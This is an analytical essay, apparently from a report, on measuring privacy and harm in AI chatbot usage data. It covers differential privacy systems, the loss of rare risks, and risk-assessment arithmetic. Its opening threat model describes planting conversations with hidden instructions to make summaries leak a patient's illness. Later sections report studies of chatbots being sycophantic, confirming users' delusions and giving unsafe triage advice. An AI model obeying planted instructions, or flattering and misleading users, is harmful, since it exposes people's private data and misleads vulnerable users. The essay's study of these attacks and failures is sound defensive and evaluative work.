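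Random sampling makes this attack less likely to succeed. In a hypothetical study that analyses one conversation in every 100, an attacker would need to plant 4,900 conversations to get about 49 into the sample. However many the attacker planted, the chance that the sample included the patient's own conversation would still be one in 100. If the attack succeeded 2% of the time when that conversation was included, it would work on a chosen person about once in 5,000 attempts. Someone who had described the illness in ten separate conversations would face about ten times that risk.

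Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic has created a motive and a means for an attack by publishing the clusters and giving outsiders a role in the studies. A researcher on a study, or an acquaintance who heard about it, might know the question and perhaps the dates. Anthropic's threat model includes malicious researchers, but only those who might design a harmful study. Anthropic points out that researchers can't run the tool themselves and that its staff review every design. Neither safeguard would stop a researcher with a harmless design from planting conversations through ordinary accounts.

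An attacker who targeted Anthropic's Economic Index wouldn't need to guess any dates, because it now samples conversations every day.

Annamalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) to show that people can insert conversations on a huge scale. It describes a campaign in which operators linked to Alibaba used Claude's answers to train Alibaba's models. At the campaign's peak, the operators sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, they moved to another. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

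A well-funded organisation could therefore probably produce 4,900 conversations, but they might not be included in a study. Anthropic detected the campaign, and the outside studies excluded business accounts and software that connects to Claude directly, which may have carried much of the campaign's traffic. Such an organisation might also have easier ways to learn about someone's health. A former spouse or an employer might well know the symptoms but is less likely to control thousands of accounts.

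The two sides also disagree about what an audit is for. Anthropic asked its auditors to consider realistic attackers, whereas Annamalai and colleagues think audits are most useful when they assume an attacker stronger than the one who seems most practical today. The privacy consultant who blogs as Ted, in *Research highlight*, agrees that anyone who calls a system "privacy-preserving" should say exactly which attackers it can resist. The privacy risks that Tamkin and colleagues discussed in 2024 didn't include planted conversations. Ted thought the tool might nevertheless be safe enough in practice, partly because Anthropic sampled the conversations and wasn't then sharing the results publicly, as it now does.

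Auditors could settle much of this by attacking the real tool with invented patients. They would open ordinary accounts, write the patients' conversations and plant others around them, then see what remained after Anthropic's usual checks. A few hundred patients would be enough if Anthropic deliberately included their conversations in the sample. If none of 300 patients' illnesses appeared in the final descriptions, the attack's success rate on sampled conversations would very probably be below 1%. If a real study sampled one conversation in 100, the risk to a chosen person would then be below one in 10,000. Anthropic could give the auditors the true sampling rate without publishing it.

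The auditors should run the test once without knowing the question or the dates, and once with everything an outside research partner would know. If the attack worked only with that knowledge, Anthropic could greatly reduce the risk by sampling only from dates before the researchers chose their question. If it worked without that knowledge, Anthropic's argument that planting is impractical would be wrong, and keeping the dates secret would not be enough.

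## What is lost when privacy protection gets stronger?

A company can publish its results under differential privacy if it doesn't want its users' privacy to depend on keeping dates secret or on attacks being too much trouble. The guarantee holds no matter what an attacker knows or how many conversations the attacker has planted. Annamalai and colleagues showed that layered safeguards offer no such guarantee. Differential privacy adds random error, which hardly matters for common subjects but can completely hide a rare and dangerous one.

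### What differential privacy promises

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006. Take two sets of conversations, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a single conversation the other lacks. Let M be the procedure, partly random, that turns conversations into published results. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

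Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any result, so a smaller epsilon means stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases that break this limit, and is often zero.

Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 50% chance that Maria Kowalski's conversation about her father is in the data. If delta is zero and epsilon is 1, the published results can raise that estimate to at most 73%, even if the neighbour wrote every other conversation. The limit is 51% when epsilon is 0.04 and 99.3% when epsilon is 5. A real attacker may learn much less.

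The simplest way to meet the definition is to add a random number, such as Laplace noise, to each count. Laplace noise is usually close to zero but occasionally large. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) gives the standard formula. The scale of the noise is the most that one protected person or conversation can change the count, divided by epsilon, and the standard deviation is about 1.4 times the scale.

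If epsilon is 1 and each person contributes one conversation, the scale is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. If one person may contribute 20 conversations and the guarantee must cover all of them, the standard deviation is about 28. The table shows the range that would contain 95% of published counts.

| True count | One conversation per person | Up to 20 conversations per person |
|---|---|---|
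| 50 | 47 to 53 | −10 to 110 |
| 50,000 | 49,997 to 50,003 | 49,940 to 50,060 |

Even the larger noise changes a count of 50,000 by only about 0.1%, but it makes a count of 50 almost useless.

A company can add less noise if it protects each conversation instead of each person. Someone with 20 conversations then has much weaker protection, because the epsilons add up. If epsilon is 1 for each conversation, the total is 20. A published result could then be up to e^20, or about 485 million, times as likely with that person's conversations in the data as without them, which is no practical limit.

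The alternative is to cap how much each person can contribute. If the cap is five, the standard deviation falls to about 7, but the count includes only five questions from someone who asked 20 about medicines. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that estimates a suitable cap from part of the data. The system aims for the 83rd percentile, so about one contributor in six would exceed the cap. In a study of health questions, many of those people would probably have a long illness.

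### How Urania works

Google's Urania applies differential privacy to a process like that of Anthropic Insights. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe it as the first differentially private system for summarising chatbot conversations. It works as follows:

1. An AI model summarises each conversation in up to 20 words, and software turns the summary into coordinates.
2. A private version of k-means adds noise as it looks for cluster centres, so no single conversation can have much influence on them. Software assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never releases the assignments.
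3. Software adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops any cluster that falls below a minimum.
4. A model reads the summaries of a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
5. A model writes a name and description for the cluster from those keywords alone.

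The fixed list is an important part of the protection. In the private versions, a word usually gets onto the list only if it fits many conversations. Maria's conversation might contribute "medication" and "elderly care", but "metronidazole" would probably not get onto a list of 200 words that also has to cover programming and recipes. Hidden instructions in a planted conversation could change which listed words the model picks for that conversation, but couldn't make the final description repeat a patient's own words.

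Noise can also make an empty cluster pass the minimum, and Urania then gives it keywords drawn at random from the list. It has to do this because leaving the cluster out would reveal that it was empty.

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on public chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the copy's topics Urania also found, and asked an AI judge which system's summary better described a given conversation. Each total in the table is the sum of the epsilons for clustering, keyword counts, cluster sizes and the keyword list.

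| Total epsilon | Topics Urania also found | Judge preferred Urania's summary |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 5 | 8% | 64% |

Without any noise, Urania found 91% of the topics. At the strictest setting, it lost nearly all of them, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues call this setting "high privacy", although its epsilon of 5 would still allow the neighbour's estimate to rise from 50% to 99.3%.

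The judge's preference for Urania is weak evidence that its summaries are useful. When a judge scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant speaks Russian. The Clio copy labeled this "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania labeled it "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that human readers would notice such a loss of detail more readily than the AI judge did. In a study of medicines, a judge might favor a broad label such as "Health information and support", but a safety team would learn nothing from it about blood thinners.

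The evidence on resistance to attack is also weak. Liu and colleagues ran each system 200 times on about 100 synthetic conversations, which included a sensitive health conversation in half of the runs. A simple attacker tried to tell from the summaries whether that conversation was included. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attacker scored 0.58 against the Clio copy and 0.53 against Urania. With so few runs, a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance. The copy's published steps also include neither a minimum cluster size nor a privacy check, so Anthropic's tool might have done better.

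The main case for Urania is therefore its mathematical proof, which guarantees less privacy as epsilon rises. The attack test used an epsilon of 21, which allows a single record to change the probability of a given output by a factor of more than a billion (e^21).

### Smaller epsilons and better questions

Google has since used Urania with a far smaller epsilon. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. The total epsilon for all the published statistics was at most 0.04 per conversation. Random sampling makes such a small value easier to reach, because any given conversation probably isn't in the sample. For example, if a procedure has an epsilon of 1 and each conversation has a one in 100 chance of selection, the overall epsilon is about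 0.017.

Even with this protection, the study produced about 800 clusters, including ones for logo designs, floor plans and fake photos with celebrities. This shows that strong privacy protection can involve little loss of detail when the sample is large and the subjects are common. But the study dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, and its privacy guarantee applies to each conversation rather than to each person.

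The researchers also couldn't check the labels by reading conversations, so they treat the results as directions and rough rankings rather than precise figures. Such results are good enough for comparing image styles, but may not be for deciding whether an assistant recommends dangerous doses.

Differential privacy doesn't make a summary accurate. Razeghi points out that a model writing from differentially private statistics can still reverse a comparison or mention a subject that isn't in them. His system, DP-SPIN, uses a fixed list of concepts and checks each summary against the published numbers. The fixed list also lets analysts compare one month with the next, whereas Urania may draw its clusters differently each time.

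In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested how well an analyst could use the output of several privacy-protecting systems to answer detailed questions, such as which tests doctors suggest for which symptoms. Their own system, also called SHIP, identifies the features the questions depend on, sorts conversations by those features, and publishes a table of invented conversations with similar statistics to the real ones.

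An AI agent then answered questions about WildChat using only what each system had published. With an epsilon of 1, it answered 63% correctly from SHIP's table and 6% from Urania's output. Raising epsilon to 10 increased Urania's score only to 7%. Urania's low score was therefore mostly due to the form of its output, since descriptions of clusters don't contain the statistics needed to answer the questions. SHIP had an advantage because Chen and colleagues designed it for this kind of question. They also acknowledge that the correct answers came from categories arranged in three levels, like SHIP's.

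### Keeping the text from the company

Urania limits what readers can learn from the published results, but the company still holds the conversations. Google has tried to restrict its own access in Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on its Pixel phones. According to *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025), if users agree to help improve the app, their phones encrypt some transcripts and send them to a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps data hidden from whoever operates the computer. Inside it, a small AI model sorts the transcripts by topic, and only totals with added noise come out.

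The phone can check in advance which programs will be able to decrypt its data. The hardware produces what Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* calls a cryptographic "fingerprint" of the software it is running. Outsiders can compare this fingerprint with the published code, so they don't have to rely on Google's account of what happens to the transcripts.

Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as an epsilon of 1 for each user, but in the system that Cheu and colleagues describe, it applies to each upload from a device. The two are equivalent only if each user uploads once in the period covered. If a phone sent one transcript a day, a week's uploads could have a combined epsilon of 7.

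The hardware also has weaknesses. Cheu and colleagues say that their system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the length of the encrypted data or the time taken to process it. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, the trend is towards faster hardware that gives up resistance to physical attacks. This matters because the company running the analysis may have physical access to the machines.

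Another option is to analyse the text on the phone and send only an answer. Cheu and colleagues warn that the small models that fit on a phone limit the quality of the analysis and can slow the phone down. If each phone also adds its own noise before sending its answer, the total is much less accurate. Suppose 250,000 phones each answer one yes-or-no question, sending the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. This gives an epsilon of 1, but the estimated total has a standard deviation of about 480, so a pattern that occurred on 25 phones would be impossible to detect. If a trusted server instead adds noise once at the end, the standard deviation is 1.4 for the same epsilon.

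### Why rare dangers disappear first

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is from someone who missed a dose of a blood thinner and asks whether to take two the next day. A service with 10 million conversations a day would get 1,000 of these daily. A sample of 250,000 conversations, about the size of Anthropic's outside studies, would include about 25. If a cluster must contain at least 50 conversations, the chance that the sample has enough of these to form one is less than one in 100,000.

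A sample of 500,000 conversations would contain 50 on average, but almost half the time it would contain fewer than 50. For a 95% chance of reaching 50, the company needs a sample of roughly 620,000, which would contain about 62 on average. If it also adds enough noise to protect people with up to 20 conversations each, it needs about a million conversations.

| How common the pattern is | Expected number in 250,000 | Sample needed without noise | Sample needed with noise |
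|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 250 | 62,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 | 620,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 | 6.2 million | 10 million |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the tool puts every relevant conversation in the same cluster. If half of those conversations end up in a general cluster about missed medicines, the samples must be twice as large when no noise is added. Adding noise would also make about 4% of empty clusters pass a minimum of 50, so a careful company would set a higher minimum and need an even larger sample.

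Languages that are rare in the data are affected even more. Suppose 1% of conversations are in Swahili and people ask about double doses just as often in Swahili as in other languages. A sample of 250,000 conversations would contain 2,500 in Swahili, and most likely none of those would be about a double dose. To have a 95% chance of finding 50 such questions in Swahili, the company would need about 62 million conversations, compared with about 1.2 million for a language that accounts for half of all conversations.

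Combining languages in one cluster solves this if the danger is the same in all of them. But if the assistant mistranslates "every other day" only in Swahili, a few dangerous answers would be hidden among thousands of sound ones. Dangerous answers about a herbal remedy that interacts with blood thinners would be hidden in the same way if the remedy is popular in only one immigrant community.

Noise makes the problem worse because it doesn't shrink with the group. The same standard deviation of 28 applies to a country with 50 relevant conversations and one with 50,000. Each additional question about the same conversations also uses up some of the privacy budget, the total epsilon the company allows. If ten questions share an epsilon of 1 equally, the noise in each answer is ten times as large. Chen and colleagues found that systems that discover categories from data can miss uncommon ones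 for this reason, especially when they divide the budget among many features.

When Liu and colleagues strengthened Urania's privacy protection by lowering its total epsilon from 17 to 14, the number of summaries fell by 11% and the share of topics found fell by 36%. They suspect that private clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell from their test which kinds. The test also provides little information about other languages because the model is prompted in the first step to ignore conversations that aren't in English.

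Privacy protection can hide warning signs that consist of a rare combination of common topics. At an epsilon of 10, SHIP still couldn't recover long sequences of topics within a conversation, even though the individual topics were common. Many people ask about dieting, laxatives or fainting, but a conversation that moves from one to the next could be a sign of an eating disorder that separate counts of the three topics would not reveal.

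### Larger samples, single counts and shared conversations

The most obvious remedy is a larger sample, but this weakens the protection that comes from random sampling, because any particular person's conversation is more likely to be included. With an epsilon of 1 before sampling, choosing half of all conversations instead of one in 100 raises the overall epsilon from about 0.017 to 0.62. Money is a smaller obstacle. At the 2024 price of $45 per 100,000 conversations, having a model extract facets from 620,000 would cost about $280.

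A small service, or one with few Swahili speakers, may not have enough conversations. It could collect them over a longer period, but wrong answers from a fault that appeared last week would be mixed with months of correct ones. Even with more conversations, the analyst has to increase the number of clusters, or the tool may keep putting the rare question in the same broad group.

A company that already knows what danger to look for can build a targeted classifier, which might detect only whether someone wants to double a dose of a blood thinner, and publish a single count. If the count includes each person at most once, differential privacy with an epsilon of 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of only 1.4. A true count of 25 would then usually come out between 22 and 28, and the noise would protect the people in it without a minimum cluster size.

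When a category is rare, labelling errors can outnumber the real cases. Even a classifier that correctly excludes 99.9% of other conversations would wrongly include about 250 of the 250,000, ten times the number of real cases. It would also miss any danger that its instructions didn't cover.

An analyst also can't explain a count from the count alone, and privacy rules can prevent further analysis of the same data. In Google's hardware system, each upload can contribute to only a limited number of published results. An analyst who sees an alarming number may therefore have to wait for new data before examining what the assistant told the people counted.

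Human reviewers can supply the missing detail by reading conversations that users have chosen to share, such as whether the person was already bleeding or whether the assistant misunderstood the name of a drug. But someone who believes a dangerous answer has no reason to report it, so shared conversations can't show how common such cases are. Shared conversations may also expose someone who never agreed to share anything, such as Maria's father.

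Finding the relevant conversations is also difficult. If users share one in 200 conversations on the service with 10 million a day, reviewers receive 50,000 a day. Only about five of these would be about a double dose, even if the people who ask about it share as readily as everyone else, so reviewers would need software to find them.

Companies can combine these methods. Reviewers might discover the problem in a few shared conversations and use them to write a classifier. The company could then test it on a random sample of conversations from people who had agreed to human review, run it on a million other conversations, and publish one noisy count. This would still miss dangers that didn't appear in any shared conversation. Even an accurate count of people who asked about taking a double dose wouldn't show how many took it.

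## How should usage data enter a risk assessment?

A company that has counted the conversations about medicines still doesn't know how many people came to harm. The simplest way to estimate that number is to multiply four factors:

expected harms = conversations of a kind × rate of seriously wrong answers × reliance × chance that acting on the answer causes harm

Reliance here means the share of people who act on an answer when it is seriously wrong. In an invented example, people have 1,000,000 conversations about medicines with an assistant in a month, and 1% of these, or 10,000, contain a seriously wrong answer. If people act on the answer in 30% of those 10,000 conversations, or 3,000, and 5% of those 3,000 lead to harm, the estimate is 150 cases of harm that month (1,000,000 × 1% × 30% × 5%).

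Now suppose the true value of each factor could be up to three times larger or smaller.

| Uncertain factors | Range if every error points the same way | Likely range if the errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50 to 450 | 50 to 450 |
| Three | 6 to 4,050 | 22 to 1,000 |
| All four | 2 to 12,150 | 17 to 1,350 |

The last column is narrower because independent errors partly cancel out. It assumes that the threefold range covers 95% of the possibilities for each factor. A company usually knows the number of conversations much better than the other three factors, but an exact count narrows the likely range only from 17–1,350 to 22–1,000. Better counting therefore improves the estimate only slightly unless someone also measures what happens after the question.

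| Factor | What logs can supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations of a kind | A count, corrected for labelling errors | Use of other assistants |
| Seriously wrong answers | The question as the person typed it, and the answer | Expert judgement, and facts the person left out |
| Reliance | Occasional remarks, such as "I sent it" | Surveys, interviews and trials |
| Harm | Reports from the few people who come back and describe it | Follow-up, medical or financial records, simulations |

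Multiplying averages can also mislead even when every average is correct. Suppose 10% of the people asking about medicines are highly vulnerable. They get seriously wrong answers 4% of the time, and acting on one harms them 32% of the time. For everyone else, the figures are 0.67% and 2%. The averages over all users are still 1% and 5%. But the vulnerable group has 384 cases of harm and everyone else has 36, so the total is 420 instead of the 150 we get by multiplying the averages.

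The experiment by Kempermann and colleagues suggests that this pattern is realistic, because the same answers were much less safe for highly vulnerable users. For users with low vulnerability, the answers scored slightly higher on safety than for a generic user. For the middle group, health advice scored up to a point lower and financial advice scored about the same. Kempermann and colleagues recommend rating each answer against a range of user profiles. A risk assessor could then calculate the harm separately for each group, but would need to know how many users belong to each, and logs seldom contain that information.

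### Sycophancy and the training built on it

Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance shows how usage data can change a model. Anthropic used a classifier to detect sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. The classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude sometimes agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

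The researchers chose to work on relationships because that subject had the most sycophantic conversations, although spirituality had a higher rate. In effect, they multiplied the number of conversations on each subject by its rate of sycophancy. About 4,500 of the 37,657 guidance conversations were about relationships, and a quarter of those, or about 1,100, were sycophantic. They made up a third of all the sycophantic conversations in the study.

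Anthropic then looked for a cause of the gap in sycophancy between subjects. People pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average elsewhere, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Pushback therefore explains little of the gap. If six more conversations in every 100 included pushback, and each was nine points more likely to be sycophantic as a result, the overall rate would rise by only about half a point. Hearing only one side of the story probably matters more, and Anthropic mentions this too.

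The researchers based synthetic relationship scenarios on the patterns they found, such as users criticising Claude's first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail. In training, Claude produced two replies to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against the constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. To test the new models, the researchers took real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which older models had been sycophantic. They gave each new model part of each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself. This makes the test harder because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already written.

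Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic acknowledges that many things change between models, so the new training data may not explain all of the improvement. The test also used conversations chosen because a model had failed in them, so it can't measure how often Opus 4.7 is sycophantic in ordinary use. Running the original classifier on a new random sample would measure that.

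Sycophancy matters for risk only if it changes what people think or do, and experiments suggest that it does. Stanford (2026) reports that agreeable AI advice on personal conflicts left people surer of their own side and less able to empathise with the other person. They nevertheless liked the agreeable AI better.

### From small rates to large numbers

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their values. They call these outcomes disempowerment. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone values, they mainly rated the potential for disempowerment. A small Claude model screened 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025, and a larger one rated that potential in the relevant conversations from "none" to "severe".

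The most common severe problem was "reality distortion", in which Claude might confirm a user's delusion or invent information. About 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for it. Sharma and colleagues point out that at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 like this. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis, which would be roughly 300,000 a day at that volume.

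The daily totals are useful because "fewer than one in a thousand" sounds negligible. But they are only illustrations, since the 100 million is an assumption and Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ widely between assistants. The 0.076% is also very sensitive to labelling errors, because wrongly labelling one conversation in 1,300 as severe would be enough to produce the whole figure. In the validation, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, but that standard accepts a "moderate" conversation labelled "severe".

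The rate also varies widely by subject. Potential rated moderate or severe appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% on health and wellness, but in less than 1% on software development, which made up about 40% of use. Someone assessing the risk of personal advice should therefore use the rate for the subject of the advice rather than the overall rate.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had taken actions they seemed to regret, typically sending a message that Claude had drafted, and some later wrote "It wasn't me." The researchers think these rates are probably lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may not come back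 to tell the assistant. That is plausible, but false positives raise the measured rates, and with rates this low they could outnumber the missed cases.

User ratings can't replace this kind of analysis. Among the rated conversations Sharma and colleagues examined, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations where people seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average where people seemed to have acted against their own values or accepted value judgements that weren't their own, and these conversations often included signs of regret.

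OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for users who may be in a mental health crisis. The table applies these estimates to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
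| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Adding the rows together would double-count users who show more than one sign. OpenAI also warns that its system can't catch a useful share of real cases without some false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, two thirds of the users in the second row would be false alarms.

These figures estimate how many people may need help, but they don't measure how many got a bad answer. OpenAI reports that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80% in recent traffic, depending on the subject, but it doesn't give the starting rate. For replies to suicidal users, a 65% cut would leave 7% falling short if the starting rate was 20%, but 0.7% if it was 2%.

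OpenAI gives absolute scores for a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, in which the updated model met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and says that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million users would be wrong. Clinicians who rated replies agreed on whether they were acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so the standards also leave room for disagreement.

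The findings have nevertheless affected what OpenAI tests. It decided to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, a supplement to that model's safety report, includes the first scores. In a later update, OpenAI describes "safety summaries", intended to help ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over time. They cover self-harm and harm to others, so they wouldn't help with a patient who mentions a kidney transplant one day and asks about painkillers the next. In the system cards for its new models, Anthropic has begun to monitor whether Claude's guidance is honest and respects people's autonomy.

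In these cases, usage data helped the companies decide what to test and train. Neither OpenAI's crisis disclosure nor Anthropic's guidance study estimates how many people were harmed, which would require the other factors.

### How often are answers seriously wrong?

Published error rates vary so much that choosing one can determine the result. In a study described in Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT*, chatbots answered everyday health questions with nearly 76% accuracy. Replacing the 1% error rate in the invented example with the remaining 24% would raise the estimate from 150 cases to 3,600. But an inaccurate answer isn't necessarily dangerous, so the 5% chance of harm would no longer apply. Error rates also depend on the questions asked. According to BMJ (2026), researchers who tested five chatbots with deliberately adversarial questions acknowledged that this may have overstated how common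 problematic answers are.

An error rate can depend heavily on a few cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026, on how urgently patients needed care in 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In emergencies, it recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses (52%). Those 64 responses covered two medical situations, a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and the asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, it made no such errors in 128 responses.

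The 52% is therefore strong evidence of a fault in judging some worsening conditions, but poor evidence about emergencies in general. To estimate the overall rate, a company would need to know how often users describe each kind of emergency, which it can learn from logs.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that a crisis helpline banner appeared unpredictably. For a patient who had thought about taking pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the case described only symptoms and in none when the case also included normal laboratory results. An average rate would not show that the banner never appeared when those results were included.

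The direction of an error also matters. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-5.4 recognised all 28 psychiatric emergencies but chose the right level of urgency in only 43% of all 112 cases, because it tended to recommend more urgent care than necessary. It would look dangerous if an assessment counted every mistake, but nearly perfect if it counted only missed emergencies. Because the test included only 28 emergencies, the model could still miss up to 12% of emergencies.

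The test of ChatGPT Health used cases in which clinicians had written out the patient's symptoms and history. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues measured what happens when ordinary people ask the questions. They gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of imaginary patients and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

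| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Information got lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read, users began by giving only part of the relevant information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but people often left it out of their final answer. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

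The models in this trial are now old, and the participants weren't ill. Newer models may be better at asking for missing facts. But the gap shows why a company shouldn't estimate its error rate from an exam. Unlike an exam, logs contain the incomplete questions that people actually ask. A doctor could read a random sample of them, with permission, and judge the answers.

The best direct estimate for everyday personal advice comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the trial, 2,302 UK residents talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Software checked every reply and replaced any it flagged as harmful. The researchers then reviewed the flagged replies and judged 0.09% of all replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22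 participants, or just under 1%, would have seen at least one. That is close to the 1% in the invented example, but the participants were a general sample with mostly ordinary worries, not seriously ill people asking about drug interactions.

### Do people act on the answer?

The same trial provides the most useful evidence on reliance. Two to three weeks after the conversation, 75.6% of people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of a comparison group who had talked about hobbies or interests. People weren't much more careful when the stakes were higher. Luettgau and colleagues had a model rate the stakes, and more than 60% of people still reported following advice rated high or very high.

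Raising the example's invented reliance rate from 30% to 75% increases the estimate from 150 cases to 375. Reliance can't exceed 100%, so correcting it could multiply the original estimate by at most 3.3. The rate of seriously wrong answers and the chance of harm are far below 100%, so a mistake in either could change the estimate much more.

The 75% figure also may not apply to dangerous advice. The filter had removed the replies it flagged, so the trial measured whether people follow advice that had passed a safety check. People may be more suspicious of bad advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. But harmful advice, such as a wrong dose, can come with a convincing explanation.

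People may also report following advice because they think researchers expect it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) avoids this problem by studying a decision about real money. Participants had a chance to win £97 in a lottery and said how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person and some did not discuss it. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they chose to give.

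This is consistent with the UK trial, because people already know how generous they want to be, while someone asking about a blood thinner needs a fact they don't have. It suggests that asking people whether they like advice or will follow it is a poor substitute for observing what they decide.

Reliance may also change as people get used to an assistant. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed to them changed mainly with repeated use, and less with whether it knew personal details about them. Talking to it could also affect their stated willingness to ask other people for advice. A reliance rate measured in one conversation may therefore be wrong for someone who has asked the same assistant about their health for a year.

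### What happens to people who act?

The chance of harm is the hardest factor to measure, because researchers can't ethically give people dangerous advice to see whether it harms them. They can, however, simulate the results when the consequences follow known rules. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 1,000 adults wrote their own prompts asking AI models for spending and investment advice. The researchers then simulated people who kept asking these questions and following the answers from age 22 to 89, and compared the results with a benchmark for good financial decisions. They repeated the simulation with detailed prompts written by academics, which helps separate faults in the advice from the effects of leaving information out of the prompt.

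Simulation is harder for medicine, where the effect of a double dose depends on the drug, the patient's kidney function and how soon someone notices. An assessor could use published rates of harm from similar medication errors, but those rates would come from people who made the error for other reasons.

Asking people directly gives much larger numbers. In *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), a survey for the price comparison website Uswitch, 23% of AI users said that incorrect chatbot advice had caused them a real problem. The most common of the problems listed was embarrassment (30%), followed by financial losses (25%) and health scares (24%). A health scare doesn't always involve an injury, so these answers don't measure the same thing as the 150 cases in the example. They also depend on people's own judgements about what caused their problems. The survey is more useful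 as a warning that a calculation limited to serious injury leaves out most of what users regard as harm.

### Rare harms, missing comparisons and selective publication

Ranking harms by frequency can put the most serious ones low on the list. Suppose that each month bad shopping advice costs 150 people £40 each, while 100 people ask about doubling a dose of a blood thinner. If 5% of those 100 get a seriously wrong answer, 60% of that group act on it and 30% of those who act bleed dangerously, about one person a month has a dangerous bleed. The shopping advice ranks far higher by number of cases, and strict privacy rules that hide small groups may keep the blood thinner question out of the data altogether.

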